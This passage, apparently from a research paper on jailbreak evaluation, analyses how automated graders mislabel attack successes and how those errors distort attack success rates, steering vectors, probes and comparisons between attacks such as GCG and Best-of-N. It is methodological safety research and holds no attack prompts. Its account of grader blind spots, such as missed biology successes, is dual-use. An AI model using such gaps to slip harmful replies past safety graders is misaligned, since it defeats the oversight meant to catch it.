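The HarmBench classifier was 90% accurate in Gao's comparison, so the two studies seem to conflict. The choice of replies probably explains much of the gap, because the near-chance figures cover only replies that StrongREJECT had flagged, which excluded most of the obvious refusals. Those figures suggest that a second automated grader may be a poor check on apparent successes already selected by another grader, but they don't measure a grader's accuracy on all replies.

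### False successes when real ones are rare

Let π be the true success rate, φ the share of failures that the grader records as successes, and β the share of successes that it misses. The recorded ASR is then

$$m = (1-\beta)\pi + \varphi(1-\pi).$$

Suppose 4% of 1,000 attempts succeed, and the grader marks 5% of failures as successes and misses 3% of real successes. It records about 39 of the 40 real successes and 48 false ones, so about 55% of the recorded successes are false and the recorded ASR is 8.7%. Such low success rates are realistic, since the median attack in Kirch and colleagues' data had a recorded ASR of 4% or less on three of the five models.

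Wan and colleagues ran GCG on two Llama models, and a human annotator counted 48 successes among 1,040 replies, or 4.6%. The table compares four of their eight graders with the annotator.

| Grader | Successes missed | False successes | Recorded successes that are false (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching of refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 40 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 31 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 18 |
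| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 78 |

The HarmBench classifier missed 44% of successes here, compared with under 3% in Gao's data. On Llama 3, most of its misses were replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. Wan and colleagues caution that the labels come from one person, so some mismatches may reflect different criteria rather than errors. All eight graders agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, but they disagreed on 39 of the 48 successes.

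In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of how often replies meet a defined criterion, and the grader as an imperfect instrument. If the grader's errors differ across the models or attacks being compared, the ranking can change. In Wan and colleagues' test, the HarmBench classifier gave Llama 2 a higher ASR than Llama 3 (4.4% versus 1.9%), while OpenAI Moderation gave it a lower one (3.5% versus 7.7%). The human labels showed little difference (4.2% versus 5.0%).

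### Vectors computed from mislabelled attempts

Ball and colleagues' jailbreak vectors compare requests with and without an attack, so grading affects which attacks they study but not how they calculate the vectors. A success vector, the mean activation for successful attempts minus the mean for failed ones, depends on every label. Let μ with subscripts S and F be the true means for successes and failures. Let q be the share of recorded successes that are real, and r the share of recorded failures that are actually successes. If mislabelled attempts are typical of their true group, the recorded vector is

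$$\big[q\mu_S+(1-q)\mu_F\big]-\big[r\mu_S+(1-r)\mu_F\big]=(q-r)(\mu_S-\mu_F).$$

In the 4% illustration, q is about 0.45 and r about 0.001. The vector keeps its direction but shrinks to 45% of its true length, so sampling noise matters more.

Grading errors that depend on the kind of reply can also change a success vector's direction. Suppose two attack families have unrelated success vectors, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and half of the recorded successes in each family are false because the model only repeated the question. Suppose also that prompts that lead to such replies differ from ordinary failures by 1 along the third axis. If the grader misses no successes, the recorded vectors are (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5), and their cosine is 0.5 instead of 0.

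Now suppose both attacks have the same true vector, (1, 0, 0), but the grader makes a different mistake in each family. The recorded vectors could be (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5), which have a cosine of 0.5, the same value that grading errors produced for the unrelated attacks.

### Probes tested against wrong labels

A good probe can also look poor because the labels are wrong. Suppose a probe is right about 90% of attempts, while 15% of the labels are wrong at random. The probe matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

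$$0.90\times0.85+0.10\times0.15=0.78.$$

If a probe classifies 90% of attacks correctly in each of two families, and its mistakes are independent of the labeling errors, it scores 78% in a family where 15% of the labels are wrong and 66% in one where 30% are wrong. A researcher might take the lower score as evidence of a different mechanism, although the probe works equally well in both families.

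Label quality can differ in this way even when the grader has the same error rates for every attack. The next table shows a perfect probe's score on a test set with equal numbers of recorded successes and failures, using the rates assumed earlier (5% false positives and 3% misses).

| True ASR (%) | Recorded ASR (%) | Recorded successes that are false (%) | Recorded failures that are successes (%) | Score of a perfect probe (%) |
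|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.7 | 55 | 0.1 | 72 |
| 50 | 51.0 | 5 | 3 | 96 |
| 90 | 87.8 | 0.6 | 22 | 89 |

Transfer from the second attack to the first would appear to fall from 96% to 72% only because the first attack rarely works.

Random labelling errors pull a probe's measured accuracy towards 50%, but they don't push a good probe below 50% unless the labels are worse than chance. Kirch and colleagues' probes often scored below chance on held-out attacks, so random labelling errors probably don't fully explain those scores.

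Errors tied to a topic or format are harder to detect because a probe can learn them. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a set of three automated graders missed 33% of successful jailbreaks in biology but 11.4% in cybersecurity. A probe trained on labels with this bias could improve its score by predicting failure for biology requests. If the graders miss biology successes under every attack, this shortcut will transfer between attack families and look like a signal they share. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that grader error may also vary with the length and format of replies, which many attacks change directly.

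### Partial compliance and broken output

Some replies don't fit a yes-or-no label. In one example from Ball and colleagues, a GCG prompt asks Vicuna 7B how to spread false information about a competitor. The model advises against it, lists some generic methods in one sentence and then repeats its warning. The HarmBench classifier's rules allow caveats but exclude vague answers, so even a careful grader could decide either way.

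Studies define a successful attack differently. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts partial successes as successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts partial compliance as harmful, even if the instructions would not work. Wan and colleagues counted unworkable instructions for weapons or hacking as successes, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm. A study of why models stop refusing may reasonably treat compliance alone as success, while a study of real-world risk needs a stricter criterion.

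Graded scores keep more information than success-or-failure labels, but researchers usually convert them into two classes. Wan and colleagues used one grader that scored replies from 1 to 5, and recorded an attack success rate of 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as success and 1.3% when only 5 did. A 0–10 grader was much less sensitive to the cut-off because its scores clustered at 0 and 10. Researchers can repeat a probe or vector analysis at several cut-offs, or test whether activations track the score itself. Dropping replies with intermediate scores gives cleaner groups, but removes more data from attacks that often produce partial answers.

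Steering can also lower the attack success rate by garbling replies instead of restoring refusal. Kirch and colleagues guarded against this by keeping only datasets in which at least 90% of replies passed a grammar check. To pass, a reply had to contain a noun, a verb and at least one sentence with a subject and verb, and its sentences had to average more than three tokens.

This check detects severe damage but not repetition. In one of Ball and colleagues' examples, steering made Vicuna 13B write several sentences saying that illegal activities are illegal, and this reply would probably pass. The check also allows up to 10% of replies to fail, so broken output could explain a small drop in ASR. Recording refusals, harmful answers and all other replies separately avoids this problem.

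### Small samples and repeated attempts

Ball and colleagues tested most combinations of vector and attack on 20 examples, and many of their results are zero successes out of 20. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p) to the power n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n},$$

which is about 14% for 20 trials. If the grader misses a quarter of successes, the bound rises to about 19%. One success in 20 has a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 25%, so a difference between 0% and 5% in these tests is not evidence that two vectors work differently. Bringing the bound down to 1% takes about 300 examples without a success.

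Pooling attacks gives a tighter bound, but only on their average success rate. If thirteen attacks with 20 examples each produce no successes, the upper bound on that average is about 1.1%. One of the attacks could still succeed 14% of the time, since that would raise the average by only about one percentage point.

Selecting prompts because they succeeded can also make a steering vector look more effective than it is if the model samples its replies at random. Suppose a prompt succeeds 30% of the time, and a researcher selects it after one success. If the researcher then applies a vector that has no effect and generates a new reply, the attack fails 70% of the time, so the vector seems to work. Ball and colleagues avoided this in their main tests by generating replies without random sampling. Researchers who use random sampling can generate new replies without steering and use the success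 rate of those replies as the baseline.

Repeated attempts also accumulate false positives. Many evaluations count an attack as successful if the grader flags any of several replies. With a false-positive rate of 5% and independent errors, the chance of at least one false success is 40% after 10 replies and over 99% after 100. Best-of-N is especially prone to this error because it tries up to thousands of versions of a prompt, each with small random changes. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it had the highest attack success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest after. Requiring several flagged replies makes a false success less likely.

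### Several graders and human audits

Combining two graders reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose each grader has a 5% false-positive rate and misses 3% of successes, and their errors are independent. Counting an attack as successful when either grader flags it, as Ball and colleagues did, raises the false-positive rate to 9.75% and lowers the miss rate to 0.09%. Requiring both graders to flag it lowers the false-positive rate to 0.25% but raises the miss rate to 5.9%. When successes are rare, requiring both usually means that a smaller share of the attacks labeled successful actually failed.

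Real graders share many errors, so the benefit is smaller. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measured how accurate a grader was on replies that all the other graders had misjudged. Accuracy was much lower than on the full sample, falling as low as 17%. Agreement between graders did not reliably indicate that they were right, so some human labels are still necessary.

*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of attacks that use images, shows how to test whether grading errors distort a comparison. A person labelled 250 replies from four experimental conditions, including extra cases near the grader's cut-off. The researchers used these labels to re-estimate each condition's ASR, which changed by between −3.4 and +7.2 percentage points without reversing the main results. An audit of jailbreak families would need to sample recorded successes and failures from every family, and hide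 the family from the annotator unless the reply reveals it.

Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommend multiplying the recorded ASR by the grader's precision. This removes false successes but doesn't restore missed ones. In Wan and colleagues' data, the HarmBench classifier recorded an ASR of 3.2%, and the correction lowers it to 2.6%, further from the human figure of 4.6%. A complete correction also adds the successes among recorded failures:

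$$\pi = mq+(1-m)r.$$

Estimating r is difficult when successes are rare. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reports audits of attacks on AI agents in which annotators overturned some recorded successes but no recorded failures, and notes that this doesn't imply an error rate of zero. If an audit of 50 recorded failures finds no mistakes, up to about 6% of recorded failures could still be wrong. In the 4% illustration, that would be up to about 53 missed successes among the 913 recorded failures, more than the 39 successes the grader found.

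Human labels can also be unreliable. One person labelled most of the reference replies for the MLCommons benchmark, and Wan and colleagues note that an annotator may be unable to check a claim about an unfamiliar country. Having two people independently label part of the audit helps. If there are too few human labels to train a probe, researchers can train it on automated labels and test it on the human ones. Mistakes in the automated labels may still weaken the probe, but they won't distort its test scores.
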